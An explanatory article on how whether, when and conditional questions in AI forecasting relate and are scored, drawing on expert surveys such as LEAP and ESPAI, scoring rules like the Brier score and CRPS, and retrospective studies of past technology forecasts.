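# Whether, When and Conditional Questions in AI Forecasting

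## What do whether, when and conditional questions ask?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) come in three common forms. A whether question asks for the probability that an event happens, either by a stated date or ever, such as the probability that an AI system will be able to do a surgeon's job by 2030, or at all. A when question asks for the date of the event, usually as a median year (the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened) or as several years with probabilities attached. A conditional question asks for the probability or date of one event assuming another occurs, such as the chance of a catastrophe if AI progress is fast. The rules of probability relate the three forms, so answers in one form often determine an answer in another.

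One published forecast can answer all three kinds of question. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would then rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. This prediction answers a when question. It is also conditional, because they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown of AI development. They also gave a 35–65% probability that a stronger system, able to automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028, which answers a whether question with a deadline.

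Much of the evidence on how experts answer such questions comes from two repeated surveys. One is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. At its launch, the panel had more than 300 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, along with 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who are generalists who were exceptionally accurate in past forecasting tournaments. Those tournaments were mostly about geopolitics, and the skill may not fully carry over to AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress by more than AI experts had.

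The older survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016. The *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers.

### The arrival distribution

A forecaster's arrival distribution for an event is the curve F(t), the probability they assign to the event having happened by date t. F(t) can't fall as t gets later, because an event that has happened by 2030 has also happened by 2031.

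A LEAP question from May and June 2026 gives three points on such a curve. The event was the US, the UK or the EU restricting the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put 25% on this happening by 2028 (so F(2028) = 0.25), 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034.

A dated whether question fixes a year and asks for the probability that an event will happen by then. For 2030, the answer might be 50%. A when question fixes a probability and asks for the year by which the event will reach it. For 75%, the answer might be 2034. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) treats both kinds of ESPAI answer as points on a cumulative probability curve. Half the ESPAI respondents received years and gave probabilities (the fixed-year framing), and the other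 half received probabilities and gave years (the fixed-probability framing). In theory, the two framings trace the same curve, but in practice people's answers shift with the wording.

Reading points off a curve only makes sense if everyone agrees what counts as the event, so forecasting questions come with resolution rules for deciding the answer from what happened. On 12 June 2026, two days after the LEAP survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count, though it closely resembled the event in the question, because the rules required a restriction on the release itself and Anthropic had already released the models.

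The choice of event can matter more than anything else about a when question. ESPAI asked one question about machines that could accomplish every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another about machines that could do the same for every *occupation*. In 2023 the median years were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years, although the two events sound nearly the same. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out this gap in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND.

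### "By 2030" and "ever"

"Will it happen by 2030?" and "will it ever happen?" are both whether questions, and they are easily confused. The dated question is about F(2030), while the undated one is about the level at which the curve finally flattens out, which may be 100% or well below it. A 10% chance by 2030 implies only that the final level is at least 10%; it could be 15% or 99%. A dated question resolves yes or no once the date has passed, but an "ever" question about most technologies can resolve yes on any day and never resolves no, because the event could still happen later.

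The curve's final level matters for when questions too. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 40% chance of ever happening, the curve never reaches 50% and there is no median year to report. A when question asked on its own leaves little room for that opinion, though this does little harm when nearly everybody expects the event eventually. LEAP, for example, asked for the year in which an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more, and the median expert's 50% year was 2030.

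"When" questions work less well for more contested events. ESPAI respondents gave the number of years until a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation. In Adamczewski's tabulation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000 years. A few enormous answers must have raised the mean. Some of them may well be attempts to write "never" in a box that only accepts a number, though the data can't confirm this.

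One remedy is to ask first how likely the event is to happen before some distant date, and then in what year it would happen, assuming it does. Someone who doubts the event will happen can then give a low probability and still name a sensible year. But readers have to remember that the year is a conditional forecast.

### The hazard rate

The same curve also contains the hazard rate, the chance that the event arrives in the next year given that it hasn't arrived so far. In symbols, the hazard for the year after t is

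h(t) = (F(t + 1) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

The numerator is the probability that the event happens in that year. The denominator is the probability that it has not happened by the start of the year. Dividing by it makes a big difference when F is large. In the forecast about government restrictions, F rises from 50% at the end of 2030 to 75% at the end of 2034, or about 6 percentage points a year. Over those four years, the probability that the event has not happened halves from 50% to 25%, so the hazard is about 16% a year.

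Conversely, the chance that an event has still not happened after several years is the product of the yearly chances of its not happening. A steady hazard of 10% a year gives a 41% chance of arrival within five years and 65% within ten. If the hazard stays constant for ever, however small it is, F approaches 100%. F levels off below 100% only if the hazard falls towards zero fast enough that the yearly hazards add up to a finite total. Someone who says "it may well never happen" is therefore committed to the view that the chance of the event happening in any given year, if it hasn't happened already, eventually falls towards zero.

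### Conditional forecasts and the law of total probability

A conditional question replaces F with the curve the forecaster would hold on learning that the condition was true. Some surveys consist almost entirely of such questions. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a pilot with 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters (METR, 2025). Participants predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how this would affect society, if AI systems achieved various hypothetical test results.

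The law of total probability joins conditional forecasts to unconditional ones. If O is something that may or may not happen, and U is the event of real interest, then

P(U) = P(U if O) × P(O) + P(U if not O) × P(not O).

The overall probability, P(U), is an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely each case is. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, describes an expert who first guesses that P(U) is about 10%, then considers a related event O, estimates the terms on the right-hand side of the equation, and gets 13%. (For example, a 25% chance of O, with U at 40% if O happens and 4% if it doesn't, would give 10% plus 3%.) The expert's answers are inconsistent, so at least one has to change. Molly considers the mismatch useful because it suggests that the expert learned something about U by thinking about O.

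The same law shows how much a stated assumption can affect a forecast. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 if there is no deliberate slowdown, but thinks a slowdown has a 20% chance of happening and would cut the probability to 10%. (These numbers are invented, and Lifland and colleagues are not committed to them.) The unconditional probability is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. This is 10 percentage points lower than the forecast that assumes no slowdown, though the person's view of the technology is the same in both.

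People tend to leave out conditions like this when they repeat a forecast. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report the 2047 figure for machines outperforming humans at every task with the proviso that science continues undisrupted, because the survey instructed respondents to assume so. As Adamczewski notes, the question about occupations, which produced the 2116 figure, carried no such instruction, so strictly speaking only the 2047 forecast is conditional.

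A conditional forecast is not necessarily a causal one. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of forecasting the economy on the assumption that the Democrats win an election. A bad economy might be the reason they won, in which case the forecast would be pessimistic even if their policies did no damage.

### A worked case: artificial general intelligence

The eighth wave of LEAP, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, put the two-step form to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that matches people across the board. The panel needed something tighter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the definition as a commercially available AI system that meets two criteria:

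- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks that person does.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The question resolves by the panel's own judgement. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists will agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year in which they expect that to happen, supposing it does. "Arrival" here therefore strictly means that a majority agrees AGI exists, which could happen later than the arrival of the technology itself. When the Institute launched LEAP, it planned waves only through 2028, so for most of the century this majority is hypothetical.

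A percentage of panelists is not necessarily a probability, so the wording of the answer also needs care. An earlier LEAP question had panelists predict what *share* of the panel would pick each of several scenarios. The Institute at first reported the answers as the scenarios' probabilities, then corrected the report. The AGI question avoids this confusion because it asks for the probability that the share exceeds one half.

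The median expert gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100. If it does arrive by then, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The law of total probability, with "arrives before 2100" as the condition, converts these into an ordinary arrival distribution. The second term is zero, since an event that doesn't happen before 2100 can't have happened by 2050, so the unconditional probability for each year is the conditional probability multiplied by 0.80.

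| By the end of | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional chance, F(t) | Average yearly hazard since the row before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% | 1.7% (since the survey) |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% | 2.6% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% | 2.0% |

The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore 40%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% in the year when the conditional chance is 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%. This is halfway between the conditional figures for 2050 and 2065, so a straight line between them puts that year near 2057. In its heading for the result, the Institute says that the median forecast is for AGI "by 2050" and doesn't mention the condition, so a reader could easily come away with a date about seven years too early.

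The curve also shows how the forecast should change if AGI does not arrive. If it has not arrived by 2050, 60% of the original probability remains, and 40 of those 60 points lie between 2050 and 2100. The chance of arrival before 2100 therefore drops from 80% to two thirds. If AGI still has not arrived by 2065, the chance drops to one half.

The survey doesn't estimate the probability that AGI will ever arrive. The remaining 20% covers the possibilities that AGI arrives after 2100, that it never arrives, and that a system meets the definition but most panelists refuse to say so.

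This arithmetic treats "the median expert" as one person, but the 80% and 2050 are median answers to two different questions and may have come from different people. Taking medians along a single set of curves is fairly harmless, since Adamczewski finds that the median of the probabilities and the median of the years lead to the same curve. Multiplying medians from two different questions can give the wrong result. For example, if three experts give 95%, 80% and 30% for arrival before 2100 and, in the same order, 30%, 90% and 50% for arrival by 2050 if it arrives at all, the medians are 80% and 50%, with a product of 40%. But the experts' own unconditional chances by 2050 are 28.5%, 72% and 15%, with a median of 28.5%. The shortcut would be exact if the experts ranked in the same order on both questions. Without the individual answers, the 40% and the 2057 illustrate how the forms connect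 but are only rough estimates of what the typical panelist believes.

### Three separate targets

Whether, when and conditional questions are linked by arithmetic, but an answer to one leaves the others largely open, as LEAP's results show. Superforecasters and experts both gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100, but the superforecasters' median year was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. For an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, the groups disagreed about whether it would happen but not about when. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster 70%. If it does happen, both groups put the chance that it happens by 2031 at 25% and by 2035 at 50%. Multiplying these probabilities gives a 31% chance by 2035 for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters, a difference that comes entirely from the whether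 question.

A forecaster can do well on one form of question and badly on another. Suppose someone in 2026 is sure that a technology will come and expects it in 2028. If it arrives in 2045, that person was right about whether and badly wrong about when. A sceptic who said "not by 2030, and not ever" would be right about the date and wrong about whether it would come. Another sceptic might say that the technology probably can't be built, but that if it can, it will be built by 2030. If it then arrives in 2029, that sceptic misjudged whether but got the conditional date right. "Right" here means only that the forecast leaned the right way, since one outcome can't prove a 70% forecast right or wrong.

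A conditional forecast can't be tested if its condition is never met. A forecaster may understand how rapid AI progress would affect the risk of catastrophe without knowing how likely rapid progress is. If progress turns out to be slow, their forecast of the risk under rapid progress can't be scored. This is one reason whether, when and conditional questions need different scoring methods.

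## How is each form scored, and can the scores be compared?

We can judge 70% forecasts from a few hundred outcomes, but not from one. The simplest test is calibration. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) defines a forecaster as well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events they give a 30% chance actually happen.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing anything about individual events. Suppose five of ten events happen. A forecaster who said 50% each time is perfectly calibrated. Another who said 80% for the five that happened and 20% for the five that didn't is badly calibrated, because the events they gave 80% all happened and those they gave 20% never did, but their forecasts are much more useful. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) also argues that calibration can penalise useful forecasting. Comparisons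 of forecasters therefore usually rely on scoring rules, which turn each forecast and its outcome into a number.

### Scoring a whether question

The Brier score is (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. In the example above, the person who always said 50% averages 0.25 and the other person averages 0.04.

The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe, and in no other way. If someone believes the probability is q but says p, they should expect a score of

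(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is zero only when p equals q. The second part remains even for a forecaster who knows the chances exactly. It is 0.25 for a coin flip and about 0.05 for an event with a 5% chance.

Some plausible-looking rules are not proper. The forecasting platform Metaculus gives an example in its *Scores FAQ*, a rule that awards points equal to the probability given to whatever happened. Forecasters do best under this rule by exaggerating. If the question is whether a fair die will land on six, the honest answer of 17% earns 0.72 points on average, while an answer of 5% earns 0.80.

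The logarithmic score, −ln(probability given to what happened), is also strictly proper. It differs from the Brier score mostly for probabilities near 0% or 100%. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% improves their logarithmic score by 0.009 if the event happens and worsens it by 2.3 if it doesn't. The same move worsens their Brier score by less than 0.02 if the event doesn't happen. The logarithmic score is therefore better when the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters, as it does for catastrophes, but a single overconfident miss can dominate a forecaster's average.

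Brier scores are hard to read because their units are squared probabilities. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds propose a "Brier Index" of (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, which is 50% for always forecasting 50% and 100% for perfect foresight. A Brier score of 0.086 becomes about 71%, which doesn't mean the forecaster got 71% of the questions right. On a single question, the index depends only on the absolute error, so the best strategy is to say 0% or 100%. This means the index isn't strictly proper for single questions, although the paper describes it as strictly proper, and it is only safe as a summary of many questions.

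### Scoring a date

An answer to a when question can be a whole arrival distribution, F. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares F with the curve that events actually drew, which is 0 until the event happens and 1 from then on:

CRPS = ∫ (F(s) − 1{the event has happened by s})² ds.

For any date s, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will it happen by s?". The CRPS adds up these scores over every possible deadline, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) explain in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. With one deadline a year, the integral becomes a sum of yearly Brier scores.

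Suppose forecaster A gives an event a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 30% by 2028, 60% by 2029 and 80% by 2030. Forecaster B thinks it will either happen soon or take a long time. The event happens in 2028.

| Deadline (end of) | Happened by then? | A's forecast | A's Brier score | B's forecast | B's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | No | 10% | 0.01 | 40% | 0.16 |
| 2028 | Yes | 30% | 0.49 | 50% | 0.25 |
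| 2029 | Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 55% | 0.20 |
| 2030 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 60% | 0.16 |
| Sum | | | 0.70 | | 0.77 |

A would have scored very well if the question had asked only about 2027, but much worse than someone tossing a coin, and worse than B, if it had asked only about 2028. A's beliefs are the same in both cases. A whether question with a deadline tests the curve at one point, so the score depends partly on which deadline the question writer chose. Summed over all four years, A's score is slightly better than B's.

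The CRPS is in units of time. If someone is certain of a single year, their score is the number of years they were off by. If the event happened in 2028, someone sure of 2031 would score 1 for each of the 2028, 2029 and 2030 deadlines, a total of 3.

The logarithmic score also works for dates, but it uses only the probability given to the actual date. A gave 2028 a 20% chance (30% minus 10%) and scores 1.61, while B gave it 10% and scores 2.30. A forecaster who had put nearly all the probability on 2029 would get no credit for being only a year off.

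Proper scoring rules matter as much for when questions as for whether questions. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) simulated the failure times of 10,000 products. One of five imaginary forecasters used the correct distribution, and another had the same information but predicted failures too early. The CRPS and the logarithmic score both ranked the correct forecaster first. An improper rule, which awarded points equal to the probability density at the actual failure time, ranked the forecaster who predicted too early first.

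The CRPS works only if the forecast has a finite average date, which is awkward for questions about AI. A left 20% for dates after 2030. If that 20% means "never", every later year adds 0.2² = 0.04 to A's score, and the total grows without limit even though the event happened in 2028. The usual fix is to put a weight inside the integral, which gives the threshold-weighted CRPS that *Weighted scoringRules* (2023) describes. Meteorologists use such weights to focus on extreme rainfall. For dates, a weight of 1 up to some final year and 0 afterwards keeps the score finite, and the table above uses 2030 as the final year. If the date falls outside the question's range, Metaculus instead treats the forecast as an answer to a yes/no question about whether that would happen.

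### Events that have not happened yet

Historical studies of technology forecasts often measure temporal error, the gap between the predicted and actual dates, which can't be calculated for an event that never happened. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) mentions the forecast that flying cars would be commonplace by 2010. It counts as a failure but has no temporal error, so the average leaves out some of the worst predictions. Suppose someone predicted ten inventions for 2010, four of them arrived in 2012 and the other six still don't exist at the end of 2026. The average temporal error is two years for the four that arrived, but at least 10.4 years for all ten if each missing invention counts as at least 16 years late.

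Scoring whether questions early skews the results towards yes, because a "by 2030" question can resolve yes on any day but can resolve no only when 2030 is over. Suppose there are 200 such questions, each with a true probability of 30%. Half have passed their deadlines, with 30 resolving yes and 70 no. The others are halfway to their deadlines, and 15 have resolved yes so far. Of the 115 resolved questions, 45 resolved yes, or 39%, so a forecaster who correctly gave every question 30% appears to have been 9 percentage points too low. If the questions are about AI milestones, an early tally will tend to make it look as though forecasters underestimated AI progress, whether or not they did.

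Lehmann found this bias in a simulation and in real forecasts. In the simulation, the forecaster knew the true distribution of dates for each of 100,000 events, yet the forecasts looked too low at every check except the last, by which time all the deadlines had passed. Among 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, only 35 had deadlines after the data was collected. All 35 had resolved yes, because they could not yet have resolved no, and including them raised the observed frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points. These questions made up less than 2% of the sample, so a set made up mainly of long-range questions could have a much larger bias.

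The simplest remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if it has already resolved. This wastes data, and a question with a 2060 deadline would not be scored until then.

Early resolution can also let forecasters game a score that averages their forecasts over time. Metaculus gives the example "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?". Before 2030, this question can only resolve yes, so a forecaster could start near 100% and lower the forecast as 2030 approaches. If the landing came early, only the high forecasts would count. Metaculus prevents this by averaging over the whole planned life of the question and scoring the time after an early resolution as zero. As a result, people who were right sometimes get surprisingly small scores.

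### How survival analysis handles pending cases

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that studies how long it takes for something to happen, such as a death or a machine failure. If a patient is still alive when a medical study ends, the researchers know only that the patient will die after that date. Statisticians call that time of death right-censored. The answer to a when question is also right-censored if the event hasn't happened yet.

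Researchers can still score a forecast if observation ends before the event happens. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, by Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), describes a method that cuts off the forecast at the date when observation ends. It combines all later dates into a single outcome, "later than this", and then applies an ordinary proper score.

If the event still hasn't happened at the end of 2029, forecaster B has a better logarithmic score than forecaster A. B gave this outcome a 45% chance and A gave it 40%, so their scores are −ln 0.45 = 0.80 and −ln 0.40 = 0.92. But A has the better total for the yearly Brier scores up to 2029, 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.46 compared with B's 0.71, because A was rightly more doubtful about 2027 and 2028. Both rules are proper, but as Waghmare and Ziegel note, proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even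 with unlimited data, so people who compare forecasters should choose the rule before they see the results.

Taggart and colleagues prove that, with a cut-off, single-date forecasts can be scored soundly if they are medians or other quantiles, but not if they are means. The mean depends on how late the latest dates are, which the cut-off hides. This is another reason to ask for median years.

Forecasts that start on different dates have been pending for different lengths of time. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, encountered this problem with customers of a music streaming service who had joined at different times. A common shortcut is to keep the customers who have already left and drop those whose outcome is still unknown. Kvamme and Borgan show that, under this shortcut, the best-scoring strategy for customers who joined too recently to have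 a full record is to predict that all of them will leave. Their alternative is to score five-year predictions, for example, only on cases that began at least five years ago, including those where the event happened early.

Patients in medical studies may also drop out at unpredictable times, so statisticians must correct for the chance of dropping out. Jonkers and colleagues found that if this correction depends on the forecast being scored, the correct forecast can rank last. For most forecasting questions the cut-off is today's date, so this problem doesn't arise.

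No method can score the part of a forecast that lies beyond the cut-off. Two years of data can't test a five-year probability without further assumptions. For example, two people might agree about the chance of AGI up to 2035 but disagree about what happens if it hasn't arrived by then, with one certain it will come by 2050 and the other certain it never will. Any valid scoring method will give them the same score until after 2035.

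### Base rates and difficulty

A forecaster with no insight can get a good Brier score on rare events. If 5% of the events in a set happen and someone says 5% every time, their average score is 0.0475. If half the events happen and they say 50% every time, it is 0.25. A score of 0.10 would therefore be poor on the first set and impressive on the second. Events are also less likely to happen by the earlier deadlines in a when question, so A's score of 0.01 for 2027 partly reflects how rarely events happen within a year.

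Base rates are only one reason some questions are harder than others. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) notes that forecasters of sports or the weather may score better than forecasters of new social movements just because they have more data. He also found that most past long-range forecasting exercises had no baseline for judging how hard the questions were.

In ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of how well language models forecast, raw Brier scores stopped being comparable once different models had answered different questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes an adjusted score that gives less credit for success on easy questions and smaller penalties for failure on hard ones. The adjustment depends on overlap between the sets of questions that forecasters answered,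 though the overlap can be indirect. GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so the comparison between them depended entirely on other models that had answered some of the same questions.

### Conditions that never come true

The usual rule for conditional questions is that if the condition isn't met, the forecast is void and nobody gains or loses. In symbols, the penalty for a conditional probability p is (p − y)² if the condition O comes true, and 0 otherwise. The expected penalty is P(O) multiplied by the ordinary expected Brier score in the cases where O happens. A forecaster who can't influence O therefore still does best by giving their honest conditional probability, however unlikely O is. (Voiding can create other incentives when somebody will act on the forecast.)

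Conditional questions lose data because a forecast is scored only if its condition is met. If each of 100 questions has a condition with a 10% chance, only about ten forecasts will be scored. The problem is worse when the questions share a condition. If a hundred forecasts all assume very rapid AI progress, either all of them will be scored or none will. The scored forecasts also mostly have likely conditions, so a good record on them is weak evidence of accuracy on forecasts with unlikely ones.

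A survey can reduce the loss by asking for the probability of U both if O happens and if it doesn't. One of the two answers will then always count. The difference between them is often what people want to know, but it can't be tested directly on a single question because only one of the two cases can occur.

When questions in the two-step form have the same weakness. LEAP panelists gave a year for AGI on the assumption that it arrives before 2100. If it doesn't, all their answers are void. If it arrives in 2030, the median answer of 2050 will look much too late, and that answer can't be scored in the other possible futures where it would have been about right. Converting the answers into an unconditional curve avoids some of these problems. The curve gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so if AGI has not arrived by the end of that year, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.04 for that deadline,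 and nobody has to wait until 2100 to score it.

### What a fair comparison needs

Metaculus staff compared two of the forms on questions about AI. The community's median forecast had a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 yes/no questions and a CRPS of 0.096 on 88 questions about numbers or dates. The staff had rescaled each range to run from 0 to 1, which makes the CRPS an average of Brier scores, and they concluded that forecasters did better on the number and date questions.

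People may be better at "when" than at "whether", but these figures can't establish that. The yes/no questions covered different events from the range questions, which asked about quantities as well as dates. The baselines also differ. A forecaster who knows nothing scores 0.25 by answering 50% to a yes/no question, but would have scored 0.172 on the range questions by spreading their probability evenly, because deadlines near the ends of a range are easy. The community's error was 17% below the baseline on yes/no questions and 44% below it on range questions.

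Even that correction depends on the range. Suppose forecaster A is sure the event will happen by 2031. Over the four deadlines from 2027 to 2030, A's average yearly score is 0.175, which is worse than the 0.094 from spreading the probability evenly over those years. If the question writer had made the range 2027 to 2050, A's average would drop to 0.03, because A gets a perfect score for the last 20 years. An even spread over the longer range would score 0.27, so A's unchanged forecast would easily beat it.

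A fair test would therefore start with one set of events and one set of forecasters, who give their whole arrival distributions on the same day. The date matters because forecasts improve as the answer becomes clearer. Metaculus's Brier score was 0.126 when averaged over the whole life of each question, and lower when it included only the final forecasts, according to the author's reply to a reader of the online post *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*. Both forms also need a baseline from the same source, such as an earlier forecast curve or the other participants. Metaculus's "peer score" uses the other participants. It is the average difference between one person's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question.

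The logarithmic score then allows an exact split. A gave a 20% chance to 2028. This is the 80% chance that the event would happen by 2030, multiplied by a 25% chance that it would happen in 2028 if it happened by 2030. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

−ln 0.20 = −ln 0.80 − ln 0.25, or 1.61 = 0.22 + 1.39.

A scored 0.22 for whether and 1.39 for when. Someone who said 50% for whether would have scored 0.69, so A did well on whether. Someone who gave each of the four years an equal chance would also have scored 1.39 for when, so A did no better than an even spread. One event isn't enough to judge A's skill, but averages over many events could show whether a group is better at one than the other. The score for when is void if the event doesn't happen by 2030, so the two averages would cover different numbers of events. A careful analyst would also compare them on just the events that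 happened.

Comparing the score of a conditional forecast (the probability of U if O happens) with that of an unconditional forecast of U would be wrong, even if both were made on the same day and only cases where O happened are counted. The unconditional forecast has to allow for the possibility that O doesn't happen, so it will usually score worse for reasons unrelated to skill. A better baseline is a simple rule that also assumes O happens, such as how often events like U followed events like O in the past.

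## Were past technology forecasts better on whether than on when?

A fair comparison of whether and when forecasts needs a single set of events and forecasters who give full probability distributions over arrival dates. Old technology forecasts rarely take that form. Most are statements in reports and books that an invention would exist by a certain year, with no probability given. Researchers have checked thousands of these statements against what happened. Their best-known conclusion is that experts are good at predicting whether a technology will arrive, while trend lines are good at predicting when. Later data from the same research group suggest the opposite. The records also contain very few predictions that something will *not* happen, so they barely test how well forecasters can identify technologies that won't arrive.

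### The 2013 claim

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested whether nine attributes of a forecast, such as its method, its time horizon and the type of technology, affected its accuracy. Only method and horizon made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend line, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

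Fye and colleagues found that "expert sourcing", which collects specialists' opinions, produced the most realised forecasts, meaning those whose event happened, whether or not on the predicted date. Quantitative methods were more accurate overall. The researchers took this as a sign that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are better at predicting when.

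Their measure of accuracy combines whether an event happened with when it happened. Kott and Perconti (2018) explain in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that a forecast succeeded if the event came within 30% of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. A forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would succeed if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Of forecasts for the next ten years, 38–39% succeeded, compared with only 14% of longer-range ones. The failures include forecasts of events that came too early, too late or never.

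The number of forecasts that came true is weak evidence of skill, because it depends on how many forecasts each method supplied. Even the share that came true would not show which method had more skill, because the experts and the trend analysts were predicting different things. Someone who predicts faster computers will have more forecasts come true than someone who predicts a cure for ageing, whatever their skill.

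The sample was also fairly small. The Tauri Group, a consultancy, ran the project behind the paper for the US Department of Defense and verified 310 forecasts, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Carie Mullins, who co-wrote the paper, enlarged the sample in a 2012 report. Her team went through 300 documents, extracted 2,279 forecasts, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess and verified 1,055. Forecasts based on numerical trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion, and six of the eight methods did significantly better than a random guess. But Mullins couldn't build a model that predicted a forecast's accuracy from its attributes. New Space Economy attributes the finding about "if" and "when" to the 2013 paper, not to this larger sample.

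### The long-range test

Mullins studied forecasts again in 2018, this time for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. The team determined the outcomes of 435 forecasts made at least ten years ahead, taken from 16 documents. Only 128 were about technology. The rest were about population, the economy, energy, the environment and natural resources.

Mullins dropped 12 forecasts whose dates were wrong by more than 23 years, then reported how many of the rest had come true at some point. The table below shows the shares calculated from those counts, leaving out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

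| Method | Forecasts | Realised | Share realised | Share of realised forecasts within the 30% window | Mean temporal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert sourcing | 58 | 19 | 33% | 53% | 10.05 years |
| Gaming and scenarios | 128 | 64 | 50% | 63% | 6.74 years |
| Models | 107 | 63 | 59% | 65% | 5.02 years |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 25 | 69% | 60% | 7.30 years |
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 52 | 67% | 73% | 5.41 years |

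Experts were the least accurate both on whether predicted events would happen and on when. Only a third of their forecasts ever came true, compared with two thirds of those based on quantitative trends, which reverses the 2013 pattern.

The overall success rate is the share of forecasts that were realised multiplied by the share of those that were well timed. This was 33% × 53% = 17% for experts and 67% × 73% = 49% for quantitative trends. Experts trailed the trends more on whether forecasts came true than on when, because their share of realised forecasts was half as high, while their share of well-timed ones was nearly three quarters as high.

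Excluding the 12 outliers made the experts' dates look more accurate. All 12 events had happened, and three of the forecasts were from experts and two from quantitative trends. Including them barely changes the share of forecasts realised (36% for experts and 68% for trends), but it raises the mean error to 13.0 years for experts and 6.3 for trends.

The comparison between methods is still far from fair. About half of the quantitative-trend forecasts came from one United Nations report on urban and rural population. A city that keeps growing will eventually pass almost any predicted size, so such forecasts mostly test timing. The expert forecasts covered far more unusual developments and looked further ahead, with about a quarter looking more than 35 years ahead.

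Even a single document could contain both easy and hard predictions. In a 1976 report, NASA predicted that the US would collect more data in space than it had in 1974, and that life-support systems for large crews in space or on the Moon could recycle everything by 2000. The data prediction came true easily, but the life-support prediction still had not when Mullins's team looked again in 2018.

The choice of documents seems to matter a great deal. Under the same 30% rule, 33–37% of the forecasts in the 2018 study succeeded, with no significant difference between horizons of ten years and more than twenty. For technology forecasts alone, the success rate was 37%, compared with the 2013 figure of 14% for long-range technology forecasts.

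### One study from 1964

Sixty of the 61 expert forecasts came from *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964), published by the RAND Corporation. Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questions separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Eighty-two people took part, in panels on science, population, automation, space, war prevention and weapons. About half were RAND staff or consultants.

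Members of the science panel first gave the probability of each breakthrough arriving in each of several periods, which is close to an arrival distribution. Gordon and Helmer then worked out the year by which each person thought the breakthrough had a 50% chance of arriving. "Never" was a permitted answer. The two researchers also recorded whether a panel disagreed about whether something would happen or about when. The space panel, for example, agreed that people would mine and manufacture rocket propellant on the Moon but not on the date. The median answer was 1990, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1980 to 2020. Nobody had done it by 2020, so the panel's dates were too early, but it could still be right that people will do it eventually.

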